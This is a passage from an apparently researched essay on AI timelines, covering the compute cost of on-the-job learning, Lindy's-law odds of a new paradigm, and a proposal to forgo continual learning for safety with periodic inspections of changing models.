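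But suppose a model needed 1,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same thing from the same experience. Then learning one job would cost $2.25 million, and the whole training run would cover only about 900 jobs. Greenblatt acknowledged in his reply to the 2025 essay that superintelligence might not follow so rapidly if sample-efficient learning was very expensive. At $2.25 million per job, no small business would buy an AI editor that learned like a person, but a laboratory spending billions of dollars on research might well buy an AI researcher that did. Learning on the job could therefore arrive in AI research years before it spread to the rest of the economy, even if both needed it.

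Algorithms still seem to be far from learning as much as a person does from the same amount of computation. Greenblatt put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations, the same as his figure for a human lifetime, and GPT-3 could not do anybody's job. He estimates that today's methods would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with the same computation. That is a large improvement, but GPT-4 couldn't learn a job either.

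The comparison may unfairly favor people, because it leaves out what they gain from evolution. When Sohl-Dickstein compared human and machine computation in *Advice for a (young) investigator*, an audience member suggested multiplying the human figure by billions of years of evolution. He replied that the human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred relate to the development of the nervous system. Evolution therefore can't have given people much ready-made knowledge. But it could have given them a very good learning method, and even a short program can take an enormous search to find. The lifetime figure suggests how much computation it might take to run such a method, but doesn't include the search needed to discover one.

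### Whether needing a new paradigm buys time

Many sceptics conclude that AGI must be far away if discovering that method requires a new paradigm. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that this doesn't follow. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Nine years had passed since the transformer and the first LLMs, so by this rule the next advance of that size should come in about nine years.

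The law also gives the odds of an earlier date. If today is a random moment between two advances and t years have passed since the last one, the chance of the next within w years is w/(t + w). For t = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years. Alexander made the same calculation for modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, and got a 25% chance within about five years. People who think LLMs are enough to reach AGI expect it at about that time anyway.

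The answer depends on the starting date used. The last row of this table applies the law to catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have been trying to overcome since 1989.

| Starting point | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 40% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 27% |
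| Catastrophic forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 14% |

Alexander's rows estimate when some great advance will come, but that advance may not bring continual learning. Reasoning models, which he dates to 2024, were a major advance and did not bring it. If only one great advance in three would, his 25% falls to about 8% for the next one. Still, even 14% within six years is far above 0.1%. There are also far more AI researchers now than in 1989, and Alexander expects them, and eventually AI itself, to bring the next paradigm sooner than the law implies.

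He also argued that a new paradigm would take effect quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thought developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. A commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* countered that much of what makes modern LLMs work would fit into a 30-page guide, but still took many years of research to discover. Another reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs don't lead to AGI, since the success of LLMs is why people expect AGI soon at all.

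The first version of a new paradigm might also learn too slowly to be employable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined having to correct such a system 200 times before it changed its behaviour.

Alexander's last argument is that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling LLMs still works, and that when scaling stops working they will quickly try the alternatives they already have. That switch could be years away if scaling keeps improving models at mathematics and programming but never teaches them a particular job, because laboratories could keep making money from LLMs with little pressure to try anything else. Automated research would shorten the wait, because trying the alternatives would take less time and fewer people.

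### Leaving continual learning out on purpose

Amodei has suggested that one way to make AI safe might be for developers not to let models learn on the job. In February 2026, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that fixed weights make it somewhat easier to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on the values its developers intend, because millions of copies in different situations are all the same agent. He said that learning on the job would introduce new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He remained sceptical of international treaties but thought that an agreement to take one path and not another at least wasn't "dead on arrival".

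Transformer reported a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Patel agreed that a check before release would mean little for a model that changed every day, and proposed monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He said he knew of little research on keeping a model's values stable while its weights keep changing.

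Developers would give up little by following Amodei's suggestion if broad training and a long context window can replace most learning on the job, as he thinks they might. If Patel is right about the third premise, developers would give up most of the value of automating office work, and a laboratory that broke the agreement could gain customers who would find it hard to leave.

An agreement would also have to define what it forbids. A rule against changing weights during use would still allow Cursor to update Composer frequently and a laboratory to retrain an automated AI researcher every month on its own experiments. Such a rule might slow the spread of AI through ordinary jobs but barely slow recursive self-improvement. A minimum interval between versions, say three months, would leave more time for testing and would also apply to laboratories' internal models, but inspectors would need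 access to those models to enforce it.
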